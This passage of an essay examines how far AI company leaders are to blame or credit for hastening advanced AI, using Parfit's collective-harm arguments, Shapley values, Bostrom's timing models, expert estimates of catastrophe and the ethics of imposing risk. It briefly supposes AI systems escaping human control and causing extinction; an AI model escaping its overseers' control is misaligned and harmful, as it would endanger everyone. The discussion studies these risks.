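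In the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", Parfit (1984) imagines two people, X and Y, who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so he would still have died if only one of them had fired. If we judge each act only by its own effects, neither X nor Y did anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that *together* harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

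To decide who belongs to the group, Parfit counts only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Here that is X and Y. The man would also have lived if X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, so without the limit to the smallest group, Astaire could be included even though he had nothing to do with the death.

The same reasoning applies if three laboratories each release an AI system that escapes human control, and any one of the systems would have caused a catastrophe on its own. None of the laboratories can excuse itself by pointing to the other two. If all three had instead found the same cure for a disease, they would share the credit.

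A hired killer whose substitute stays at home is a harder case for Parfit's rule. The substitute was willing to kill but did nothing, so the killer's act isn't part of a set of harmful acts. Hinton's excuse is of this kind, because it relies on people who *would* have done his work. Williams's idea seems more useful here. The killer is responsible because he did the killing, and the substitute's willingness reflects badly on the substitute. Otherwise a killer would be less to blame if many other people in his town were also willing to kill.

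Parfit still thinks replacements matter, though. Suppose you can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and you know that someone else will save the life if you don't, but nobody else can save the arm. Parfit says you should save the arm, and this is clearly right. What other people will do matters a great deal when you are choosing how to help, even though it does not excuse people who have done harm together.

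Certainty matters in that example, and AI leaders don't have it. Parfit warns against ignoring small chances when the stakes are very high. A nuclear engineer who ignored every one-in-a-million risk would make a terrible mistake, because a reactor has many parts and each could fail on any day. Suppose an AI company adds one percentage point to the risk of human extinction, and there is a 95% chance that a rival would have added the same risk if the company hadn't existed. The company then adds an expected 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000, which is 4 million expected deaths among the about 8 billion people alive. The same calculation applies to benefits, so a leader who was probably replaceable could still have done a great deal of expected good.

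Parfit also asks what people could have persuaded each other to do. If a group could have done better together, a member who could have persuaded the others should have done so, even if that member made the best choice available given what the others were doing. AI leaders often say that stopping alone would be pointless, but their near-simultaneous calls for a slower pace in September 2026 suggest that persuasion was at least possible by then. It is much less clear that it would have worked in 2015 or 2023, but a leader who relies on this excuse should be able to say how hard they tried to persuade the others.

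### Whether the excuse also removes credit

The excuse that someone else would have done it seems to apply to credit as well as blame, even though AI leaders would find it convenient to use it only for harm. If someone else would have created the dangers of AI without Hinton, someone else would presumably have created its benefits too. So if being replaceable clears him of blame for the dangers, it seems that, to be consistent, we must also deny him credit for the benefits.

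One problem with this symmetry is that a person can be replaceable in one respect and not in another. Perhaps any company would have launched a popular chatbot, but only one would have tested it carefully first. The leader of that company would deserve credit for the testing but very little for the chatbot. A reckless leader, by contrast, might have been the only person willing to skip the tests, while many others could have produced the same benefits.

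There is also a moral difference between endangering people and helping them. If I drive home drunk, it is hardly an excuse that my friend would have driven the same car just as drunk. Everyone has a duty not to endanger others, and my friend's readiness to break that duty does not release me from it. Thanks seem to depend more on whether the help was needed. If I stop to help a neighbour whose car has broken down, and three other drivers were about to stop, she should still thank me, but she owes me less than if I had been the only driver on the road.

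If that is right, being replaceable reduces credit more than it reduces blame. A leader who took an unjustified risk and was easy to replace might deserve most of the blame for the risk but only a little credit for the good result. But the claim that someone else would have taken the risk doesn't show whether it was justified.

A defender of the symmetry could reply that we blame the replaceable drunk driver mainly to discourage others, not because he deserves it. I find this hard to believe of the two gunmen, who would seem just as guilty if nobody ever heard of the case.

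### Three rules for dividing responsibility

Several people have tried to quantify shared responsibility. Let *N* be everyone involved in producing a result, and let *v*(*S*) be the value of what some group *S* would have achieved alone.

The **but-for test** measures a person's counterfactual impact:

but-for impact of *i* = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill defending this test: "What matters is not who does good but whether good is done".

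Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a **degree of responsibility**. They ask how many other things would have to change before the result depended on the person in question. If the smallest possible number of changes is *k*, then:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

For example, if a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one voter could change the result, so *k* is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. Someone who did not help cause the result has a responsibility of 0.

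The **Shapley value**, which comes from the mathematics of cooperation, is a person's average added contribution. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time, and that each gets credit for whatever they add on arrival. The Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of arrival:

Shapley value of *i* = Σ [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

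The sum covers every group *S* that does not include *i*, where *s* is the number of people in *S* and *n* is the total number of people. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argues that the Shapley value is a better measure than the but-for test because the shares always add up to the total and equal contributors get equal shares. Gottfried Leibniz and Isaac Newton both invented calculus, so each has a but-for impact of zero, and these impacts don't add up to the value of calculus. The Shapley value gives each of them half. Sempere also imagines ten people who each copy and release GPT-2, where the first release does all the damage. Under the but-for test none of them is responsible, while under the Shapley value each is responsible for a tenth of the damage.

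Suppose three laboratories each build the same useful AI system, and any one of them would have been enough. Under the but-for test, each gets 0. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, each gets 1/3, because the other two would have to drop out before the result depended on it. Each also has a Shapley value of 1/3, because the first laboratory to arrive adds all the value, and each arrives first in a third of the possible orders.

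Now suppose that company A makes the only chips that can run the system, while laboratories B and C could each build it using those chips. A is essential, but only one of B and C is. There are six possible orders of arrival:

| Order | Who completes the system |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the system in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3, while laboratories B and C get 1/6 each. Under the but-for test, A gets 1 and B and C get 0. Under Chockler and Halpern's rule, A's responsibility is 1, and B and C get 1/2 each because it would take only one change, the other laboratory dropping out, to make either of them essential.

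The degrees of responsibility in this example measure how close each participant was to being decisive. They add up to 2, so they aren't shares of a whole. That may be acceptable for blame, since two people who plan a murder can both be fully guilty, but it makes no sense for dividing a prize.

The rules also disagree about acceleration. Suppose three laboratories, each working alone, would bring a capability forward by 12, 8 and 6 months compared with a world containing none of them. The capability arrives when the fastest laboratory reaches it, so together they bring it forward by 12 months. Under the but-for test, the fastest laboratory gets credit for the 4 months by which it beat the second, and the others get none. The Shapley values are 7, 3 and 2 months, which add up to 12. This example ignores the pressure that laboratories put on one another, but it shows why a leader can look much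 less important under one rule than under another.

Chockler and Halpern account for what people knew with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the responsibility a person could have expected to have before acting. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle has a live bullet, but none of them knows which, the man who fired it is wholly responsible for the death, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose an AI founder thinks there is a 25% chance that nobody else would build a dangerous system, and a 75% chance that two others will each build one anyway. The founder's degree of blame for the harm would be 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 1/2. Chockler and Halpern add that in court, what a person should have known may matter more than what they did know.

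They are clear that none of this is a moral verdict. Their definitions deliberately leave out alternatives and intentions. President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but to decide whether he acted wrongly, one must also consider his alternatives and their likely results.

### What happens when two laboratories merge

The Shapley value is flawed because a merger between two participants can change a third's share even when everyone does the same work. Suppose laboratories B and C merge but keep both teams, so that either team could still build the system. The only participants are now the chip company, A, and the merged laboratory. Both are essential, so each gets 1/2. A's share has fallen from 2/3 to 1/2, although it made the same chips.

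Sempere's own examples show this too. In one, an Indian state vaccinates 30% of its 10 million people, and a charity's reminders raise that to 35%. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, but for about 45,000 if it counts as ten separate agencies, all of them essential.

Chockler and Halpern's rule has the same problem. When any one of three laboratories is enough to produce the outcome, each has a responsibility of 1/3. If two of them merge, the third laboratory's responsibility rises to 1/2, because only one other company would have to drop out for the outcome to depend on the third. Only the but-for test gives the third laboratory the same responsibility, 0, before and after the merger.

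In AI, there is no obvious way to count the participants. Anthropic could count as one participant, seven founders, or thousands of employees and investors, and an exact percentage of credit for Amodei would depend heavily on that choice. The rules can still support the rougher conclusion that when several people were each enough to produce a result, they do not all get zero credit or blame.

### Credit for walking at the front

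In *Leading The Parade*, the researcher John Wentworth compares many famous people to the person with the baton at the front of a marching band, who is walking only slightly ahead of everyone else. Wentworth suspects that if the leader wandered down a side street, the band would be briefly confused and then continue along the planned route.

Wentworth argues that somebody else would probably have invented calculus soon without Newton and Leibniz, even though they are among the most famous mathematicians in history. He contrasts them with Claude Shannon, who founded information theory. The work Shannon built on was about 20 years old, and nobody else had made much progress with it, so Wentworth thinks information theory arrived decades earlier because of Shannon. He concludes that fame is a very poor guide to who made a difference.

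Some readers disagreed, arguing that only two people invented calculus and that perhaps no more than five people alive at the time could have done it. If so, a discovery can have two discoverers and still have been at some risk of a long delay. One reader also wanted to give people credit simply for doing the work, and applied the same idea to blame. With only three leading AI laboratories, each seemed to this reader to add significantly to the danger, whereas any one of several hundred would have seemed less to blame. That judgement fits the Shapley value and Chockler and Halpern's rule, under which each laboratory's share of blame shrinks as the number of laboratories grows, but not the but-for test, under which each gets no blame in either case.

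A related argument was about whether people should choose actions that maximise their Shapley value. Sempere imagines two donors, Alice and Bob, with $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If they fund the joint project, each has a but-for impact of 15, because it would fail if either donor pulled out. But-for impact therefore favours the joint project, although the separate projects would produce 20 units in total. Shapley values correctly favour the separate projects, which give each donor 10 rather than 7.5.

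But if Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project and can't get his money back, Alice can add 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding her own project. If she compares her 7.5-unit share of the joint project with 10, she will choose the worse option. Critics of the Shapley value recognised this as Parfit's old objection to counting shares. In one of his examples, four people are enough to save 100 trapped miners, and four have already volunteered. A fifth person who joins them could claim a fifth of the credit, or 20 lives, but should save ten other people instead.

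Defenders replied that Alice should treat Bob's payment as a fixed fact and calculate her Shapley value from there, which gives the right answer of 15. They also pointed out that donors deal with each other repeatedly, so their choices are seldom completely fixed. The same is true of AI companies. A leader deciding whether to build a larger model should ask what difference building it will make, including how rivals will react. The Shapley value is more useful afterwards, for dividing credit among people who succeeded together.

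Wentworth suggests judging whether a company's founder matters by whether they can repeat their success elsewhere and whether the company does much worse after they leave. The evidence on Amodei is mixed. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 after he left, so it could evidently manage without him. But he also helped build a second company that came to lead the field.

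## Was hastening AI a good bet when it was made?

If an AI leader brought advanced AI forward by some months, that changed everyone's chances of a good or a terrible future. Whether it was a good bet depends on what could be known at the time, so a good outcome would not settle the question. Someone who spends the family savings on lottery tickets has made a bad bet even if one wins.

The usual way to judge a bet is by its expected value, the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. If a rescue has a 90% chance of saving 10 people and a 10% chance of killing 50, it saves an expected 9 people and kills an expected 5, so its expected value is 4 lives saved. The main benefit of hastening AI is that some people live because a cure came sooner, and the main drawback is an added chance of catastrophe.

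### Risky surgery

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years, has made the most detailed attempt at this calculation. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary mortality, from which about 170,000 people die each day. A patient with severe heart disease may sensibly accept an operation that could kill him today if it is likely to give him many more years.

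Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He takes the average person to have 40 years left. If the launch goes well, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

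(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

### How long to wait

A patient can also put off an operation until a better surgeon is available. In Bostrom's next model, safety research makes the launch less dangerous every year, but people keep dying in the meantime. Expected remaining life, if the launch happens after *t* years, is:

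*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

Here *p*₀ is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. A person's yearly chance of dying is *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years a person can then expect to live.

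Expected life is longest when the launch happens at:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If this is negative, it is best to launch at once. Some of the resulting waits are:

| Yearly cut in risk from safety research | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
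| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly cuts in risk are relative, so a 10% cut lowers a 20% risk to 18%. The best waits are short when research reduces risk very quickly, because there is soon little risk left to remove, and also when it barely reduces risk, because waiting achieves little.

The formula amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). When research cuts the risk by 10% a year, that level is about 19%. A risk that starts at 20% reaches it in eight months, and one that starts at 5% is already below it.

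Bostrom's answers depend quite heavily on what people value. With a 20% risk today and a 10% yearly cut in that risk, the basic wait is eight months. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the wait grows to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, there should be no wait. If, in addition, each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, the wait is 1.1 years. A reader of the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations, and the wait rose from eight months to 11 years.

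The basic model also exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes a yearly chance of dying of 1 in 40, which means that 2.5% of people die in the first year. The actual rate is 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive. Bostrom's figure gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. With the real death rate, the model's rule is to launch when the risk has fallen to about 6% rather than 19%, which lengthens the wait from eight months to roughly ten years.

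A person's age matters for the same reason. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will bring, so they lose almost nothing by waiting a few years. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive the wait, and Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch.

### Hurrying first and pausing later

The strongest support for haste in Bostrom's paper comes from a later model, which separates the time before AGI exists from a pause between building and releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them.

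In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away. Research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then, at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after AGI exists, and by 25% over the following year. If the risk starts at 20% and someone controls the whole schedule, the best plan is to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch comes 3.7 years earlier than by default.

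On this view, a leader who hurried in 2020 could have been right, even if hurrying at the end would be reckless. But the plan depends on the pause. If a leader speeds up the whole field and competition then makes stopping impossible, the leader has carried out only the dangerous part of the plan. Bostrom notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of pauses, assumes that a rival starting six months behind would take about 12 months to overtake a leader that stopped. That is nearly long enough for the pause in this scenario, but in Bostrom's model the best pause lasts several years when the starting risk is very high.

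### A leader who only moves the date

Comparing launching now with never launching is the wrong way to judge nearly every AI leader. If someone else would have built the same AI a few months later, only the people who died in those months would have missed out on the 1,400 years.

Suppose a leader brings advanced AI forward by three months, or about 91 days. At 170,000 deaths a day, the greatest possible saving is:

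91.25 × 170,000 ≈ 15.5 million lives

A catastrophe that killed everyone would cost about 8.3 billion lives. The benefit and the cost are equal when the added risk is:

15.5 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.19%

So hurrying is expected to cause more deaths than it prevents if it adds more than about 0.19 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, for example by raising it from 10% to 10.2%. The limit grows with the time gained, so bringing AI forward by a year would justify adding up to about 0.75 points.

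The 15.5 million is a maximum, reached only if every death becomes preventable on the day advanced AI arrives. If AI could prevent only half of all deaths, the limit would be 0.09 points. Even if cures took ten years to reach everyone, AI arriving three months earlier would still get them to everyone three months sooner and save about the same number of lives. That would not be true if something other than AI determined when the cures reached everyone, such as how fast people could build hospitals.

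Other assumptions also change the limit, but not by much. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone whenever it arrives, each person saved by the early cure has a 10% chance of dying in the catastrophe, so the limit falls to 0.17 points. Earlier AI might protect people from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. If those have a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone, three months of protection raises the limit by 0.025 points. And if AI made life twice as good without lengthening it, getting AI three months earlier would justify about 0.3 points of risk for someone with 40 years left.

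Nobody can measure such small changes in risk directly. But the limit can be restated in terms of how much good safety research does in three months. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year and AI would have arrived with a 10% risk, arriving three months early adds about 0.27 points, which is too much. If AI would have arrived with a 5% risk, the same haste adds about 0.13 points, which is acceptable. The break-even level for other rates of progress is:

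| Yearly cut in risk from safety research | Arriving 3 months early saves lives if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 43% |
| 10% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 1% |

Someone who defends hastening AI therefore needs to believe either that AI is fairly safe already or that waiting would not make it much safer. The second belief has some support, because researchers may learn little about a powerful system before it exists, and the money that speeds up AI can also pay for safety research.

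But delay also gives people other than safety researchers time to prepare. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* points out that a slower transition gives institutions more warning of problems. If AGI arrived in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, the world would also have 8 to 18 more years of progress in fields such as philosophy and institutional design.

Delay can also be dangerous, because a company's existing systems may cause harm while it does its research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of when an AI company should wait, finds that waiting an extra month is worthwhile only if that month's research removes more later risk than the month adds. Suppose a month of research would reduce the risk from a company's future work from 5% to 4.8%. The company should wait if its current systems would add 0.1 percentage points of risk during that month,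 but if the research would achieve nothing, waiting would only add risk.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Experts' estimates of the risk differ enough to change whether hastening AI was a good bet. The best-known come from a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of 1,321 answers was 5%, while a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the medians for differently worded questions were also 5%, except for one of 10%.

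If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the median researcher should think that speeding up AI by three months was barely a good bet, while a researcher who puts the risk at 10% should think it was a bad one.

Several prominent people give much higher estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures of 46% for Paul Christiano, more than 80% for the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. It also warns that the figures are hard to compare, since some people mean extinction, others mean a permanent loss of control, and many give no time limit. People who worry about AI are also more likely to answer questions about it. At a public Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's median estimate was about 50%.

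Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the AI Impacts survey's framing of the question encouraged alarming answers. That is a reason not to treat 5% as a measurement, but a weaker reason to think the true risk is lower, because the wording of a question is not evidence about AI.

In a newer set of forecasts, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in May and June how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Forecasters explained that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt.

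Those two futures differ in more than timing, since very powerful AI might never arrive in the slow one. But if it arrives ten years later, and the delay accounts for the whole 8-point gap, each three months of haste adds 0.2 points, almost exactly the break-even figure. If the delay is 20 years, each three months adds only 0.1 points, and haste is the better bet. Haste also looks better if many people would survive the catastrophe, as this definition allows.

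Asking AI doesn't settle the matter either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and nine-tenths of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. These estimates vary much less than people's do, but the models all learned from what people had written, so the estimates are not independent. The estimates of specialists in the field and of superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, still differ about tenfold.

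The estimates that matter most for judging AI leaders are their own, because those show what the leaders thought they were risking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei put the chance of a disaster "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. It also quotes Sam Altman, who in early 2015, a few months before his proposal to Musk, called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

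Amodei's estimate may include disasters that many people would survive. If it roughly measures everyone's chance of dying, and research cuts the risk by 10% a year, then by his own numbers speeding up AI was a bad bet unless it did some other good. Amodei would reply that it did good by putting a more careful company in the lead.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

So far the sum has counted only people alive today. Bostrom chose this restriction deliberately, which surprised many readers because he is one of the best-known advocates of caring about the distant future. Tarsney's *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* names him as a proponent of longtermism, the view that people who want to do as much good as possible should focus mainly on the very long run.

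In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. If humanity could otherwise flourish for a million years, three months is a four-millionth of that time. Gaining those months would justify at most 0.000025 percentage points of added extinction risk, about 1/7,500 of the earlier limit of 0.19. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10,000 years.

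Even this tiny benefit may not be real. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that speeding up progress has lasting value only if it does not also bring forward the end of humanity. If something unrelated to progress, such as a natural disaster, will end humanity on a fixed date, then speeding up progress by three months gives people three more months at the most advanced stage they ever reach. But if the end comes from a technology that humanity will eventually invent, it also comes three months sooner, so people gain no extra time.

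Caring about future people is not a reason to delay superintelligence forever, because humanity could die out from another cause in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of superintelligence against the protection it could give. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, superintelligence would remove them, and safety research cuts AI's risk by a tenth each year. Waiting then makes sense until AI's risk falls to about 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that people who care only about their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

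Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom as a major influence, attacks him in *Full speed ahead!* for leaving future people out. He also accuses Bostrom of giving himself deniability, because Bostrom can say that he only worked out what one moral view implies, while others use the result to justify racing ahead. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper leaves out consent, and argues that it misrepresents what living people want. He thinks an ordinary person would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Jan Kulveit made a similar point, that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end.

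Bostrom replied that he does not claim that counting only existing people is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics and is worth studying separately. He also pointed out that concern for family can be a reason to speed up AI, since people with elderly parents have a reason to want cures sooner. That answers part of Kulveit's objection, but not the part about the world ending, which Bostrom set aside for another paper.

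Matthew Barnett of Mechanize is much more willing to conclude that AI should be sped up, arguing that delay would deprive people now living of medical progress that could save them. The comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include a detailed version of this case, which holds that most people care far more about whether their parents get Alzheimer's disease than about humanity's distant future. The evidence offered is that people are having fewer children, political debate is mostly about the living, and countries keep burning cheap fossil fuels despite the harm to later generations.

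This is good evidence that most people are not longtermists, but a much weaker concern for future generations is enough to support caution. Suppose someone thinks that losing all future generations would be as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, and adds the two losses together. That puts a very modest value on humanity's future, yet it halves the acceptable risk for speeding up AI by three months, from 0.19 to 0.09 points. The rerun of Bostrom's model, in which a 10% sacrifice turned eight months into 11 years, supports the same conclusion.

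### Killing some people to save others

A reader found a different problem in a footnote where Bostrom writes that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies therefore counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Under the simplest model, it would also be worth killing 97% of humanity to give the remaining 3% lives of 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. The reader added that Bostrom's gamble is arguably even worse, because the surviving 3% could at least have descendants.

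Bostrom answered that 97% is the level of risk below which life expectancy rises, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. He also said that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the numbers are the same, and that such killing would leave people with very unequal lives.

Both replies are reasonable, but the second also weakens the case for haste, because if killing is worse than failing to save, expected deaths are not all that matters. At the break-even point, a leader who hurries saves up to 15.5 million people from dying of ordinary causes and adds a risk of 15.5 million expected deaths. Many people would think a surgeon who killed one patient for every patient saved had done wrong, not merely failed to do any good overall. On that view, the acceptable added risk is below 0.19 percentage points.

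Counting deaths can mislead in other ways. Bostrom notes that AI which escaped human control might not kill everyone, which would make a given chance of losing control less bad. Several readers replied that a future could be worse than death, such as one where a few people use AI to dominate everyone else permanently. Another reader doubted that life extension would reach the poor.

### The danger of a less careful rival

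The best argument for haste may be that a careless company might build superintelligence first if a careful one slows down, rather than that haste would cure diseases sooner.

Suppose a careful company would create a 5% risk of catastrophe and its rival a 15% risk, and each has an even chance of finishing first. The overall risk is 10%. By working faster, the careful company raises its chance of winning to 60%, but it also raises its own risk to 6%. The overall risk becomes:

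0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 15% = 9.6%

Haste has cut the risk by 0.4 percentage points, which is worth about 33 million expected lives. That is more than twice the most that anyone could save by bringing cures forward three months. But if the rival responds by hurrying too, the benefit disappears once the rival's risk rises by one percentage point. If the rival's risk rises to 17%, the overall risk becomes 10.4%.

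The argument also depends on the company being right that it is more careful than its rival. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, Musk feared a DeepMind victory, and Amodei believes that Anthropic makes the world safer. They can't all have been the safest. Suppose two companies each have a 5% risk, and each wrongly believes that the other's is 15%. Both speed up, which raises the risk for each to 7% without making either more likely to win.

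Similar reasoning applies to countries. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that racing would increase the risk of catastrophe, including through nuclear instability, and make safety research less effective. They doubt that the winner could dominate the losers completely, and think cooperation could provide most of the benefits at much lower risk. If winning is worth less than the racers believe, they should accept less danger to win. This is a strong objection to racing between governments that could make a deal. It is weaker against a single company in 2016, which had no way to arrange an international agreement, though it could have approached its rivals.

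Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to less cooperative countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance explosively once it ended. One reader objected that many of these describe failed pauses, and that a successful one would stop research everywhere and last until people agreed it was safe to continue. The objection is a fair defence of an ideal pause, but someone deciding whether to call for one has to consider the chance that it will fail.

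Most of these dangers come from pauses that governments impose. Bostrom is more favourable to a leading company using part of its lead for safety work, because this needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. Fear of a careless rival is not a reason to oppose this kind of delay, because a company that is six months ahead can do five months of extra safety work and still finish first if its rival keeps to the same schedule.

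## May anyone take such a risk on behalf of everyone else?

A surgeon must not operate on a patient who has refused, even if the surgeon is right that the operation is worth the risk. If he operates anyway and the patient recovers, the patient can still fairly complain. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery leaves out this need for consent. The people who hastened AI exposed about 8.3 billion others to its dangers without asking them first.

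The objection holds even if the bet had a good expected value, because expected value is the sum of everyone's gains and losses, regardless of who bears the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares a plan that gives one person a 90% chance of being killed with a plan that gives each of 100 people a 1% chance. The first plan has fewer expected deaths (0.9 versus 1), so anyone who counts only expected deaths has to choose it. Many people would think it unfair to put so much of the risk on one person.

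Hastening AI is unfair in a similar way. Suppose a leader brings advanced AI forward by three months and adds 0.19 percentage points to the chance that it kills everyone, which is about the break-even point for humanity as a whole. The most that any one person can gain is their chance of dying during those three months:

| Person | Yearly chance of dying | Greatest gain from AI three months sooner | Added risk |
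|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 0.02 points | 0.19 points |
| Average person | 0.75% | 0.19 points | 0.19 points |
| 85-year-old | about 8% | about 2 points | 0.19 points |

The 20-year-old takes on about ten times as much risk as they escape, and the 85-year-old about a tenth as much. A surgeon could offer each of them the operation separately, but an AI leader has to choose for both.

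### Is a risk that harms nobody still a wrong?

If AI goes well, the gamble of speeding it up will have killed nobody, and philosophers disagree about whether the people it endangered would have grounds for complaint.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) imagines playing Russian roulette on a man called Smith, who never finds out. She pulls the trigger, but there is no bullet under the firing pin. She thinks it is wrong to do this, but can't see that it harms Smith. Most people would rather have a bruise than a small chance of death, but that doesn't make the chance of death a harm in itself.

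Perhaps Smith has a right that other people not put him at risk. Thomson tests this with a man who carelessly throws a log onto a highway. He endangers a neighbour who walks there every morning and also, very slightly, someone in Hong Kong who might have flown in and tripped over the log. It would be strange to say he infringed the rights of everyone in the world who could have got there. If people have a right only against *high* risks, someone has to say how high and of what harm, since the log could have caused anything from a bruise to a broken neck. Thomson concludes that playing roulette on Smith is wrong simply because it puts him at high risk without a good reason, whether or not it infringes his rights.

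Her difficulties are much smaller with AI. A person in Hong Kong is in as much danger from an AI catastrophe as a person in San Francisco, and the harm is as definite as being shot. A right not to be put at risk of extinction is therefore easier to defend than a right not to be put at risk by stray logs.

The legal scholar John Oberdiek thinks people can have such a complaint even when no harm follows, because risks reduce their autonomy. If someone lays a trap on a path, even a walker who never goes near it has lost the option of stepping there safely. Similarly, a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still limited what other people on the road could safely do.

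Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), a review by the law professor Anthony Sebok, objects that a risk can pass without changing anyone's options. If I secretly fire a revolver at you over dinner and the chamber is empty, you have the same options afterwards as before. Kenneth Simons, who reviewed Oberdiek's later book for Jotwell, has a better counterexample. A surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge in a patient, and it could cause fatal bleeding at any time. The danger is the same whatever the patient does, so the comparison with a trap fails, yet he obviously has a complaint against the surgeon. An AI that could kill everyone is much more like the sponge than the trap, because nobody can avoid it.

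Others disagree about whether the risk is itself a harm. Adriana Placani, in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that it can be when someone intentionally imposes it on people who have not consented. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* argues that three recent attempts to show this all fail. The answer matters little here, because imposing a risk could wrong people without harming them, just as reading someone's diary and putting it back can.

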